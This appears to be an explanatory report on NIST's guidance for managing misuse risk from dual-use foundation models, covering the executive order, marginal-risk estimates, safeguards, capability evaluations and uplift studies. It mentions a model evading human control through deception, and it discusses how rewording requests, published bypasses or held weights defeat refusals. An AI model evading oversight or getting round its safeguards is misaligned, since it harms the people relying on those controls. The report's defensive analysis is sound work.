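# NIST guidance on foundation-model misuse, adversarial machine learning and secure AI development

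## NIST's AI guidance and the executive order that commissioned it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It has worked on AI since at least February 2019, when President Donald Trump told it to plan the federal government's part in AI standards (NIST, 2025). During 2024 NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, a draft guide for developers on preventing misuse of their models, a catalogue of secure practices for building models, and Dioptra, a free software platform for testing models under attack. President Joe Biden had commissioned most of this work in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

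### Voluntary guidance and how it acquires force

NIST does not regulate AI companies and cannot license their models or fine them. Its authority over security mainly covers the government's own computers, according to the statement of legal authority in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, NIST writes security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, and the Secretary of Commerce can make some of them binding on federal agencies. They apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree. Use outside the government is voluntary, and NIST also described the guidelines and test infrastructure it would build under Biden's order as a voluntary resource.

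Voluntary guidance can still become binding, usually because someone else adopts it. The simplest way is through a contract. Booth and colleagues describe an agreement between the buyer of an AI system and the company that built the system or trained its underlying model. The agreement sets out which party is responsible for each security practice and how each will attest that it has met its responsibilities. A supplier that skips a practice it agreed to follow is then in breach of contract, even though NIST only recommended the practice.

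The federal government is such a large customer that its purchasing rules can have the same effect on a whole industry. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of practices for building software with fewer vulnerabilities, is already partly used this way. Booth and colleagues note that it has supported Executive Order 14028, an earlier order on cybersecurity, in strengthening the security of the software supply chain. The link to purchasing is newer for AI. NIST lists a memorandum between its AI testing centre and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI in federal procurement.

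President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) wrote NIST's guidance into a legal duty in two places. Section 4.2 invoked the Defense Production Act to make companies developing the most capable models give the government reports that included the results of red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST". (Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find a system's flaws.) Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any red-team results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication by the model. No company had to reach a particular score, but NIST's choice of tests would have shaped what the government learned.

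The second place was section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, which gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety and security guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, senior White House officials were to coordinate steps toward mandating all or suitable parts of them, through regulation or otherwise. If the order had been fully carried out, parts of NIST's voluntary framework might well have become compulsory in those industries.

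KPMG (2026), the consultancy, suggests that regulators may also come to use another voluntary NIST document, a draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, as a benchmark of diligence. KPMG sells compliance advice, so it has some reason to overstate the importance of such documents. But its suggestion is plausible, because a regulator deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs something to compare the company's conduct with, and a published federal document is the obvious candidate.

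### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (AI RMF, 2023) is older and more general than the 2024 documents. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, so it does not depend on Biden's order. It is meant for any organisation, in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and it has four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies and lines of responsibility and applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems: Map means working out the setting in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, Measure means assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. Because the framework is so broad, a hospital buying scheduling software and a laboratory training a frontier model are given the same four functions. Developers need a companion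 document to learn which risks are peculiar to text generators, how to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, or how to stop a thief from copying the model itself.

### What the order told NIST to produce

Biden ordered several such companions in section 4.1(a), which has two parts. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to produce them.

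Section 4.1(a)(i) called for guidelines and best practices for developing and deploying AI systems, to promote consensus industry standards. Clause (A) required a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST responded with the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which lists 12 risks and just over 200 actions for managing them, keyed to the AI RMF. Clause (B) required a companion to the SSDF covering secure development practices for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". NIST published this as SP 800-218A (Booth et al.). Clause (C) required NIST to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

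Section 4.1(a)(ii) required NIST to establish guidelines that would enable developers, especially developers of dual-use foundation models, to run red-team tests, with an exception for AI inside national security systems. Under clause (A), this included guidelines on assessing and managing the safety, security and trustworthiness of dual-use foundation models. The resulting document is NIST AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), now in its second draft. It covers more than red-teaming, beginning with identifying risks before any test and continuing into monitoring after release. By that draft, the institute also cited the 2020 Act and an October 2024 presidential memorandum on national security as a basis for the document. The memorandum directed the institute to issue guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks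 of these models.

Clause (B) of section 4.1(a)(ii) directed NIST to work with the Secretary of Energy and the director of the National Science Foundation to develop testing environments, such as testbeds, and help make them available. NIST released Dioptra in response to this clause.

Two other requirements in the order are peripheral to model security. Section 4.5 called for a report on synthetic content within 240 days and guidance 180 days after that, which led to NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4). Section 11(b) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce a plan on global AI standards, which NIST published as AI 100-5.

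None of the clauses above commissioned the taxonomy of attacks (NIST AI 100-2), which covers adversarial machine learning (AML), the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. NIST had released a draft in March 2023, more than seven months before Biden signed the order. Booth and colleagues say they drew on the taxonomy, among other NIST research, for SP 800-218A.

### The package of 26 July 2024

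NIST met the deadline on the day it fell due. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* presented five products. Three were final versions of drafts released on 29 April, and the other two were new to the public.

| Product | Tasking in the order | Status on 26 July 2024 | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Final | Organisations that use the AI RMF and face the risks of generative AI |
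| Secure development practices (SP 800-218A) | 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Final | Producers of AI models, producers of systems that use them, and buyers of those systems |
| Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards (AI 100-5) | 11(b)(i) | Final | US participants in international standards work |
| Managing Misuse Risk (AI 800-1) | 4.1(a)(ii)(A) | Initial public draft | Developers of foundation models |
| Dioptra | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Software, free to download | AI developers and customers, including government agencies and smaller businesses |

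The U.S. Department of Commerce's release of the same title also announced related work from elsewhere in the department, including an update on when inventions involving AI qualify for a patent and a report on models with widely available weights. Weights are the learned numbers that define a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. Section 4.6 of Biden's executive order had assigned the report to another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The policy question of whether developers should publish weights therefore fell to NTIA rather than NIST, though it bears on nearly everything in the misuse draft.

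NIST releases a public draft for comment before it decides whether to issue a final version, and it may rewrite the draft heavily or abandon it. A final publication has passed the agency's editorial review board (for SP 800-218A, on 25 July, one day before release) and gives a buyer or an agency a settled text to cite. According to Booth and colleagues, existing federal requirements stay in force until NIST completes a new publication, although agencies may want to track drafts to plan ahead. AI 800-1 has only been issued as a draft. NIST took comments on the first version until 9 September 2024 and issued a second draft in January 2025. Final publications can also change. Booth and colleagues invite suggestions at any time, and NIST is now revising the AI RMF.

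The US AI Safety Institute, NIST's testing centre for AI, wrote AI 800-1. It was later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST (2025) announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), amid a general switch in federal documents from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" that Trump ordered in September 2026.

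### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

The term "foundation model" usually means a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) of the order defines a narrower class, the dual-use foundation model. A model in this class must be trained on broad data, be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training. It "generally" uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its training data instead of relying on labels that people supply. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it performs very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

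The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" leave the list open, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute used that freedom in its draft to also cover sexual abuse imagery of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. The draft is narrower than the definition on the third example. A model can meet the definition because it might evade human control, but the draft covers only deliberate misuse by people, not accidental harms.

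The phrase about easy modification includes models that look harmless on release. A model already qualifies if a little further training would make it good at designing attacks. The order does not specify how much further training still counts as "easily" modifying a model.

The size test, by contrast, excludes models, but its threshold of "at least tens of billions" of parameters is inexact. A model with 7 billion parameters falls outside the definition and one with 70 billion meets the size test, while the status of one with 15 billion is debatable. Small models are excluded however dangerous they may be, and specialised models, such as those that work only on protein sequences, are excluded because they lack the required breadth. The AI Safety Institute, the definition's main user at NIST, acknowledges in a footnote to the second draft that people can also misuse many smaller, domain-specific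 models in harmful ways. Elsewhere in the draft, it describes parameter counts, amount of data and computing power as heuristics of limited precision whose relationship to capability and misuse risk is uncertain.

For the compulsory reports under section 4.2 Biden used a different yardstick. Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The two tests pick out different models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need

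6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Such a model easily meets the size test but falls short of the general reporting threshold by a factor of about sixteen. The threshold for biological data is a thousand times lower, which suggests that the order's drafters saw that the definition could miss specialised models and tried to cover them in the reporting rules, at least in the field that worried them most.

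Under the last sentence of section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to keep users from the dangerous capabilities. A chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents is still a dual-use foundation model if the underlying model has the knowledge. The institute's second draft omits the safeguards sentence when quoting the definition, but it defines its scope as consistent with section 3(k), so there is little reason to think the omission was meant to drop the rule. The rule is sound because users can sometimes get past a model's refusals through prompting, and anyone who holds the weights may be able to remove the refusals altogether. Safeguards matter later, when a developer has to judge how much risk remains and whether to release the model.

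## How the draft misuse guidance links risk assessment to release decisions

Under the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1, a developer reaches that judgement through a series of estimates, the first made before the model exists. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order behind it. NIST's accompanying announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, lists a stronger emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes from the first draft. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what malicious actors could already do with existing tools. A developer has to estimate it in some form at nearly every step.

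### The seven objectives

The draft has four layers. The first consists of seven objectives, which are outcomes a developer should aim for. The second consists of 20 practices, which are suggested ways to achieve those objectives, and the third lists recommendations for carrying out each practice well. The fourth is documentation that would let a colleague or an outsider tell whether the developer followed a practice and whether it worked.

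| Objective | Practices | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | 3 | A forecast of capabilities, a list of possible misuses and a risk estimate for each |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | 2 | Safeguards matched to capabilities, with the resources to build them |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary) | 2 | An estimate of the risk of theft, and security to match |
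| 4. Measure misuse risk associated with model deployments | 2 | Test results to check the forecasts against |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | 3 | An estimate of the remaining risk and a decision on release |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | 5 | Evidence from actual use |
| 7. Disclose misuse risk management practices | 3 | A public account of methods and results |

A developer can replace any practice in the draft with another, ideally recording why the substitute works at least as well. Planning, protection and disclosure may apply at every stage, and the institute expects developers to repeat the cycle. A footnote concedes that some objectives may not be achievable with current science, in which case following the practices counts as progress toward them. All this makes it hard for a developer to fall short of the draft. It sets no maximum level of risk for a model,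 so each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Commenters disagreed about this omission.

### From forecast to risk estimate

Objective 1 starts with a forecast of the planned model's capabilities. Because there is no model to test yet, the developer studies proxy models, which are deployed models with similar capabilities. It looks for evidence of how often people misuse them, how much they help with harmful work in practice, and how well their safeguards have held up. The institute suggests looking at less similar models too. If a weaker model already presents a risk in some field, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the planned model. The forecast is less certain the more the proxy differs from the planned model, and a developer that cannot rule out dangerous capabilities should consider testing more often during training and planning more safeguards.

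This method works best for developers who are following others, because they have many comparable models to use as proxies. A company building the most capable model in the world has no close proxies, so its forecast is least precise when a dangerous surprise is most likely.

Before training begins, the developer turns the forecast into threat profiles, which describe who might misuse the model, for what task, by what steps and with what harm. One capability can require several profiles, because a criminal organisation and a nation state would use a model that finds software vulnerabilities in different ways. Listing the steps matters because a model rarely helps with all of them. If a gang already has a 50% chance of completing one step of an attack, perfect help with that step can at most double its chance of completing the whole attack. Other steps, such as obtaining a controlled chemical,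 may depend on physical access that a text generator cannot supply.

For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The institute recommends considering how many people might attempt it, their goals and abilities, the physical obstacles they face and society's defences. Under documentation, it also suggests comparing past predictions with what proxy models did after release. This is one of the more valuable items in the draft, because a developer that kept such records would learn whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. Without them, it has little reason to trust a figure like 2%.

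Developers should assess risk against the baseline of tools that attackers already have. For rare, severe incidents the institute gives a simple formula in its appendix on cyber misuse:

marginal risk = impact × (likelihood with the model − likelihood without it).

In the "without it" case, the attacker still has search engines, ordinary hacking tools and other companies' models. There is a good case for subtracting what the attacker could do with these. Otherwise, a model that reproduces a public textbook would look as dangerous as one that solves problems the textbook leaves open, and developers would spend effort blocking information that anyone can find.

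The baseline for measuring marginal risk moves as new models are released. Suppose five companies release models one after another, and each model raises the yearly chance of some attack by half a percentage point. Every company can truthfully report the same modest marginal risk, yet the yearly chance has risen by two and a half points. The institute recommends updating estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable, which keeps the baseline accurate but doesn't stop total risk from rising. Detecting that rise would require tracking total risk from a fixed starting date, which none of the 20 practices covers.

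### Planning safeguards and protecting the weights

Under Objective 2, the developer matches each worrying capability with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. The institute recommends weighing the costs and benefits of each safeguard, comparing the risk with the developer's own tolerance, and setting out the evidence that the planned safeguards will be adequate. Some safeguards need research before they work, and a developer that discovers this shortly before launch will be tempted to release the model without them. The developer should therefore plan for the staff, money and time that safeguards require, and state in advance what it will do if they fall short in tests.

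The plan is a weaker commitment because the institute's recommendations include "increases in expected benefits" as a reason to adjust risk tolerance. Weighing benefits against risks is defensible, since people accept more risk from a useful medicine than from a useless one. But the people who estimate a model's benefits are often the people who want to launch it, so a tolerance that rises with their estimates will not restrain them much.

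Appendix B of the draft lists mitigations in six groups. How well each mitigation works depends heavily on whether outsiders can obtain the model's weights, either by theft or because the developer published them.

| Mitigation | Examples in Appendix B | If outsiders hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the model's training | Filter dangerous material from training data; train the model to refuse; make refusals harder to remove; erase harmful knowledge | Partly works, but outsiders can retrain the model |
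| Detect and block misuse | Automatic classifiers backed by human review; blocked answers; limits on offending users | Outsiders can run the model without the filters |
| Limit access to capabilities | Keep risky features for lower-risk users; restrict customers' further training of the model; log employees' use; withdraw a model | The developer no longer controls access |
| Release in stages | Serve the model from the developer's computers before publishing weights; start with a small audience | The developer cannot return to an earlier stage |
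| Build protections outside the model | Fix vulnerable infrastructure; screen orders for synthetic DNA; improve fraud filters | Still works |
| Stop development | Change the plan or delay the model if other safeguards are not enough | Too late for this model |

The institute warns that these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that developers should rely on them only as far as the evidence supports. Some also cost money or reduce transparency, researchers' access or users' privacy.

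Objective 3 deals with theft. The institute distinguishes unauthorized access, such as breaking in and copying the weights, from unauthorized use, such as a legitimate customer tricking the model into answering a forbidden question. To prevent unauthorized access, it recommends limiting which employees can reach the weights, requiring two people to act together, guarding against the transfer of very large files, and hiring testers to attempt a break-in. The developer should also consider who might try to steal the weights, since defences that would stop a lone criminal may not stop a foreign intelligence service. NIST's companion on secure development, SP 800-218A, covers the engineering in more detail.

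The draft's most demanding recommendation concerns model theft. If a developer relies on keeping a model confidential to manage misuse risk, it should build the model only when it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If it learns that this risk has grown, it should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control. Delaying a launch costs a company some revenue, but halting development can leave expensive computers idle and let competitors pull ahead, so this is a serious recommendation even in voluntary guidance. The reasoning is still sound, because a thief can use a half-finished model, and filters on the finished product will not affect the stolen copy.

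The recommendation is also narrow, because it applies only to a model that depends on keeping its weights secret. If a developer plans to publish the weights, stealing them gives attackers little that they would not soon get for free. The developer's difficulty comes at release, when it has to show that the risk is acceptable without access limits and with only the safeguards that still work once other people control the model.

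### The release decision

Once the developer has a model to test, it measures what the model can do and how easily testers can bypass the safeguards (Objective 4). It then uses the results to decide whether to release the model (Objective 5).

The developer first applies safeguards in proportion to the risk, and should have evidence that they work before relying on them. It then estimates residual risk, the misuse risk that remains with the safeguards in place. This depends on the form of release as well as on the model. The same chatbot with the same filters carries less risk when 500 vetted testers can use it than when 50 million anonymous people can. If the developer adds a safeguard late in the process, the institute suggests considering another round of red-teaming with it in place.

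If the residual risk is too high, the draft says the developer should decide whether to modify or delay the release. It might add safeguards, spend longer on a more reliable estimate or offer the model to fewer people. A limited release can also provide evidence from real use that no laboratory test provides, as long as the release itself is not very risky. Whatever the developer decides, it should record why it concluded that the risk was within its tolerance. This record is the draft's most direct link between assessment and release, because it gives others a written reason they can check later.

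Finally, the institute recommends considering a margin of safety to allow for risks the estimate has missed. After a release, attackers keep learning what a model can do for them and how to defeat its safeguards. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. The institute awkwardly defines it as the gap a developer leaves between the estimated risk and the real one, but a developer does not know the real risk and so cannot choose that gap. The institute presumably means how far below the developer's risk tolerance the estimate must fall before the model is released, which the developer can choose.

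### A worked example

Take an invented case, in which none of the figures comes from the draft. A developer has written a threat profile for a cyberattack that would shut down a payments company and cost $400 million. It estimates that the chance of such an attack in any year is 2.0% without its new model and 2.5% with it. The expected yearly loss therefore rises from $8 million to $10 million, and the marginal expected loss is

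$400 million × (0.025 − 0.020) = $2 million a year.

Tests suggest that the safeguards will stop 80% of the added risk, leaving a residual loss of $0.4 million a year. While planning under Objective 2, the developer had decided to tolerate up to $1 million a year from this threat profile, so it goes ahead with the release.

Its least certain figure is the rise of half a percentage point. The decision looks quite different if that estimate is wrong by a factor of five in either direction:

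| True rise in the yearly chance | Marginal loss | Loss left after safeguards | Compared with the $1 million tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 point | $0.4 million | $0.08 million | Acceptable even without safeguards |
| 0.5 point | $2 million | $0.4 million | Acceptable with safeguards |
| 2.5 points | $10 million | $2 million | Too high even with safeguards |

A margin of safety protects the developer against the case in the bottom row. Suppose the developer accepts that its estimate could be wrong by a factor of five and therefore requires it to be no more than a fifth of its tolerance, or $0.2 million. The planned release now fails, and the developer has to modify or delay it. If better safeguards stop 90% of the added risk instead of 80%, the estimate falls to $0.2 million and the release can proceed. If the true rise is then 2.5 points, the residual loss will be $1 million, just within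 tolerance. A margin of two would have allowed the original plan, and the same rise would have exposed the public to twice the loss the developer had said it would accept.

If the original estimate was right, a developer that applied the margin has paid for safeguards or delayed a useful product when its own risk tolerance did not require it. A margin of five can also be too small. If the true rise is 2.5 points and the original safeguards stop only 40% of the added risk, the residual loss is $6 million, fifteen times the first estimate.

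Theft changes the sum as well. Suppose there is one chance in ten that someone steals the weights at the start of the year, after which the safeguards stop nothing. On the original estimates the expected residual loss goes up from $0.4 million to

0.9 × $0.4 million + 0.1 × $2 million = $0.56 million.

That is still within the $1 million tolerance, but it would exceed the $0.5 million limit that a margin of two requires. A developer that left theft out of its calculation would not notice that the limit had been exceeded.

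### Where the chain is weakest

The institute is frank about how young these methods are, and it lists seven challenges:

1. Foundation models are general purpose, so people can misuse them in fields the developer never considered.
2. A model is only one element of misuse risk. Harm often also requires infrastructure, a means of distribution or work in the physical world, and attackers may already have better tools.
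3. Developers cannot reliably predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size, data or computing power.
4. Testers struggle to imitate real attackers, whose time and resources they may lack, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.
5. Test results may not carry over to the real world. A cheap test can suggest a danger that a more realistic one does not bear out.
6. Some assessments need scarce experts and closely guarded information.
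7. Safeguards are often brittle, since rewording a request can defeat a refusal, and methods for judging them are new.

These weaknesses are not equally serious. Poor forecasts matter less because the developer can test the actual model later and correct many of the errors. Weak tests are a bigger problem, but a developer can repeat them and hire better testers. The least reliable step is estimating how much more often harm will happen, given what a model can do, and this is where the second challenge applies. A laboratory that finds a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises cannot work out from this how many more payments companies criminals will shut down next year, because that depends on the criminals and on their victims' defences. The decision in the worked example depended entirely on an estimate of that increase.

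One attempt to estimate such numbers shows how uncertain they are. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated the total risk from each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. They then estimated how these factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to complete particular benchmark tasks. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, while a language model playing five experts gave estimates for all nine. For the ransomware scenario, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

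That gap probably exaggerates how far informed people disagree, because the simulated experts tended to give low figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. But the human experts also disagreed widely about those quantities, and disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Developers of leading models most need estimates for hard tasks. Multiplying the factors also compounds any errors. If each of the four factors is 50% too high, the total is about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), so the error in the worked example is not extreme. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

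They still defend putting numbers on these risks, arguing that figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. This seems right, because a critic has little to argue with when a developer calls a risk "moderate", but anyone can challenge a claimed rise of half a percentage point and ask for the evidence. The figures are most useful as a range. The developer can be fairly confident in a release decision that stays the same across every plausible value, but needs better evidence or a larger margin if the decision changes, as it does in the example.

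Some of that evidence could come from uplift studies, which measure how much access to a model improves a person's performance at a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft on the subject, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. An uplift study can show that novices complete more of an attack with a model's help, but even a perfect one cannot show how many people will want to try.

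The estimate of how well safeguards work is nearly as unreliable. Objective 5 depends on evidence that safeguards work, yet the institute acknowledges that there are few ways to judge whether they are adequate under real conditions. An average such as 80% can also mislead, because safeguards need not fail independently. Once someone publishes a reliable way around a model's refusals, every attacker who reads it can use it, and the figure may drop to almost nothing within a day. A company that runs the model on its own computers can try to repair the safeguard. If the weights are already public, people can keep using the old version, so the developer has to allow for that failure before releasing the model.

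## How the draft misuse guidance recommends measuring risk

Under Objective 4, a developer replaces forecasts with test results. Practice 4.1 covers whether the model can do a dangerous task or help a person do it, and Practice 4.2 covers whether a determined person can get past the safeguards. In the payments-company example, capability tests would inform the estimate that attacks become half a percentage point more likely, and safeguard tests would support the claim that the safeguards stop 80% of the added risk. A developer needs both kinds of test because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

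### Testing what the model can do

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends testing during training, after training, and again when someone builds the model into a product. Early tests can show that a model is more capable than forecast while the developer still has time to change its plans or guard the weights more closely. Testing the finished product matters because it may let the model search the web, run programs or use laboratory software, and a test of the model alone would miss the capabilities these tools add.

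The institute suggests starting with the cheapest methods, such as automated question sets, to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If a model cannot answer textbook questions about virology, its developer has little reason to hire virologists to find out whether it could guide a laboratory project. If it answers them well, or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower and more precise tests. This approach saves less money as models improve, because a model that does well on every cheap test must also take the expensive ones. Most of the cost then falls on the developers of the most capable models, which seems fair because those models are the most likely to be dangerous.

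A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best performance they could out of the model. Researchers call this elicitation. The institute recommends adjusting the prompts, training the model further on the task, and adding scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and retry. A model that fails a hacking exercise in one attempt might pass once it can run its own code, read the error message and try again. If a model fails because it declined the task, the test has measured its safeguards, and its ability remains unknown.

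Attackers may be able to do more than the evaluators did, for instance because they can spend months on a single task. The institute asks developers to allow for this gap when they interpret results but doesn't explain how to estimate it. One practical check is to record how the score changes with effort. If a team's first week of work raises a model's score on a set of tasks from 30% to 45% and its second week adds only one point, more work of the same sort will probably add little. If the second week adds ten points instead, the developer should treat 55% as a floor and assume that a patient attacker would do better.

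Scores can also be too high. A model may have memorised the answers if the test questions appeared in its training data, so the institute recommends avoiding such overlap and measuring how much remains. When a test is meant to rule out danger, this error leads to more caution, because it makes the model look more capable than it is. It does more harm when a developer compares models. Suppose a fifth of the questions were in an older model's training data and none were in the new model's. If the two scored equally, the developer might conclude that the new model is no more capable, when it is better at questions that neither was trained on.

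Even an accurate score is of little use until someone connects it to real-world events. To do this, the institute uses proxy models, which are similar models already in use. If a deployed model solved 40% of a set of hacking exercises, and a year of monitoring found little serious misuse, that is some evidence about the risk of a new model that solves 42%, but much weaker evidence about one that solves 80%. Where nobody has collected such information, the institute suggests further tests on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting.

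The developer should describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including the prompts and settings. The record should also include the results, a representative part of the test data, and an analysis of how the tasks relate to the risks. However, test questions published on the open internet can end up in the next model's training data.

### What a test result can establish

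Testers often cannot attempt the dangerous task itself, so they substitute a proxy task. The institute recommends making it at least as easy as the real harm, taking into account any difficulty that safeguards add. If everyone who could do the real task could also do the proxy, the success rate on the real task can be no higher than on the proxy:

P(success at the real task) ≤ P(success at the proxy task).

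When a proxy task is easier than the real one and 2% of testers complete it, at most about 2% of comparable attackers would complete the real task. If 90% complete the proxy, the real figure could be anywhere from zero to 90%. A low completion rate is therefore much stronger evidence about the real task than a high one. A proxy harder than the real task gives no upper limit, so testers could fail it even when the real risk is serious.

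The ceiling's reliability depends on the sample and the choice of task. Even if the true success rate were 14%, a group of 20 testers would have no successes about one time in twenty. Whether the proxy is easier than the real task is usually a matter of expert opinion. Experts know what is hard for people, but the same things are not always hard for language models, so experts can misjudge which task is easier for the model.

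Appendix C of the draft sorts test tasks by their relationship to the misuse. The institute describes five relationships, and what a developer may infer from success or failure differs among them:

| Test task | Example in Appendix C | If the model does badly | If the model does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real IT system | Strong evidence that it lacks the capability | Strong evidence that it has it |
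| Safe proxy needing the same skills | Helping a person make a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one | Strong evidence, if the skills really are the same | Strong evidence, on the same condition |
| One step of the misuse | Novices carry out an especially hard part of a laboratory procedure | It probably cannot do the whole task | The other steps remain untested |
| Task needing similar skills | Watching how models help in ordinary biology laboratories | Depends on how similar the tasks are | Depends on how similar the tasks are |
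| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Good evidence that it lacks the harder capability | Little evidence either way |

The third row needs a qualification. A model's weak performance on one step is convincing evidence of low risk when the model has to do every step itself, because failing any step means failing the whole task. It is less convincing when a person is also involved, since an attacker may be able to do that step unaided and want the model's help with another. Testers should therefore choose the steps that attackers find hardest, as the institute's example does.

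The appendix also sorts tests by the setting the model works in. The institute does not give costs for these settings, so the costs in this report are rough judgments.

| Setting | Example in Appendix C | Cost | Realism and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Widely used public benchmarks | Lowest | Least realistic; good for showing that knowledge is missing |
| Questions with tools | Biology questions, with the software a biologist would use | Low | Closer to how people use the system |
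| Computer environment | Breaking into a remote server in a hacking exercise | Moderate to build, cheap to repeat | Can come close to real attacks |
| Human interaction | An expert poses as a malicious user and grades the replies | High, because experts are scarce | Shows whether replies would be useful to a person |
| Simulated environment | Laboratory work in virtual reality | Moderate to high | Only as good as the simulation |
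| Physical environment | A person follows the model's advice in a biology laboratory | Highest | Shows whether the advice works in practice |

Realistic tests are much easier to run in computing than in biology. A practice server can be almost identical to a real one, and a program can attack it a thousand times overnight. A laboratory experiment takes weeks of people's time and must leave out the dangerous material.

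Evaluators must also grade the results. They can use a program when there is a known right answer, as in a multiple-choice test. For open-ended instructions, an expert uses a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains, and judges whether a malicious person could use the instructions. An AI system can apply the rubric faster, although the institute warns that this can introduce further error. The most convincing method is to check whether the code passed its tests or the laboratory procedure worked, because a reader may mistake fluent but wrong instructions for correct ones.

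Only a few of these tests support a claim about absolute risk. The institute reserves such claims for tasks that represent real misuse well, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in real software. Most other tests support only a comparison, for example that one model solves more practice exercises than another. Such a comparison is still useful when the developer knows how much harm people have done with the weaker model.

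### Measuring uplift

Many tasks cannot be neatly divided between a person and an AI system. For these tasks, the institute considers an uplift study, which tests the two together, the only way to get a directly meaningful measure. Researchers typically assign participants at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance.

In a hypothetical study, a developer recruits 100 novices for a harmless laboratory task that experts consider slightly easier than a dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model.

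| Group | Participants | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Internet and model | 50 | 18 | 36% |

The difference is 16 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance from one study to the next, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 50) ≈ 0.088.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about −1 to 33 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference.

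The interval includes zero, so the study found no statistically significant uplift, but reporting only that would be misleading. The best estimate is that the model nearly doubles the success rate, and the data fit an increase of 32 points as well as they fit no increase. The developer can conclude that an uplift far above 33 points is unlikely for this task, this model and similar novices. If it decided beforehand that an uplift of 20 points would call for stronger safeguards, it should add them or collect more data, because the study has not ruled out an uplift of that size.

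The study was too small. If the true uplift is 16 points, a study with 50 people in each group has only about a 44% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. About 120 people in each group would raise the chance to 80%. With 200 in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 25 points, which would show that the model helps but not whether the uplift is above or below 20 points. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many participants.

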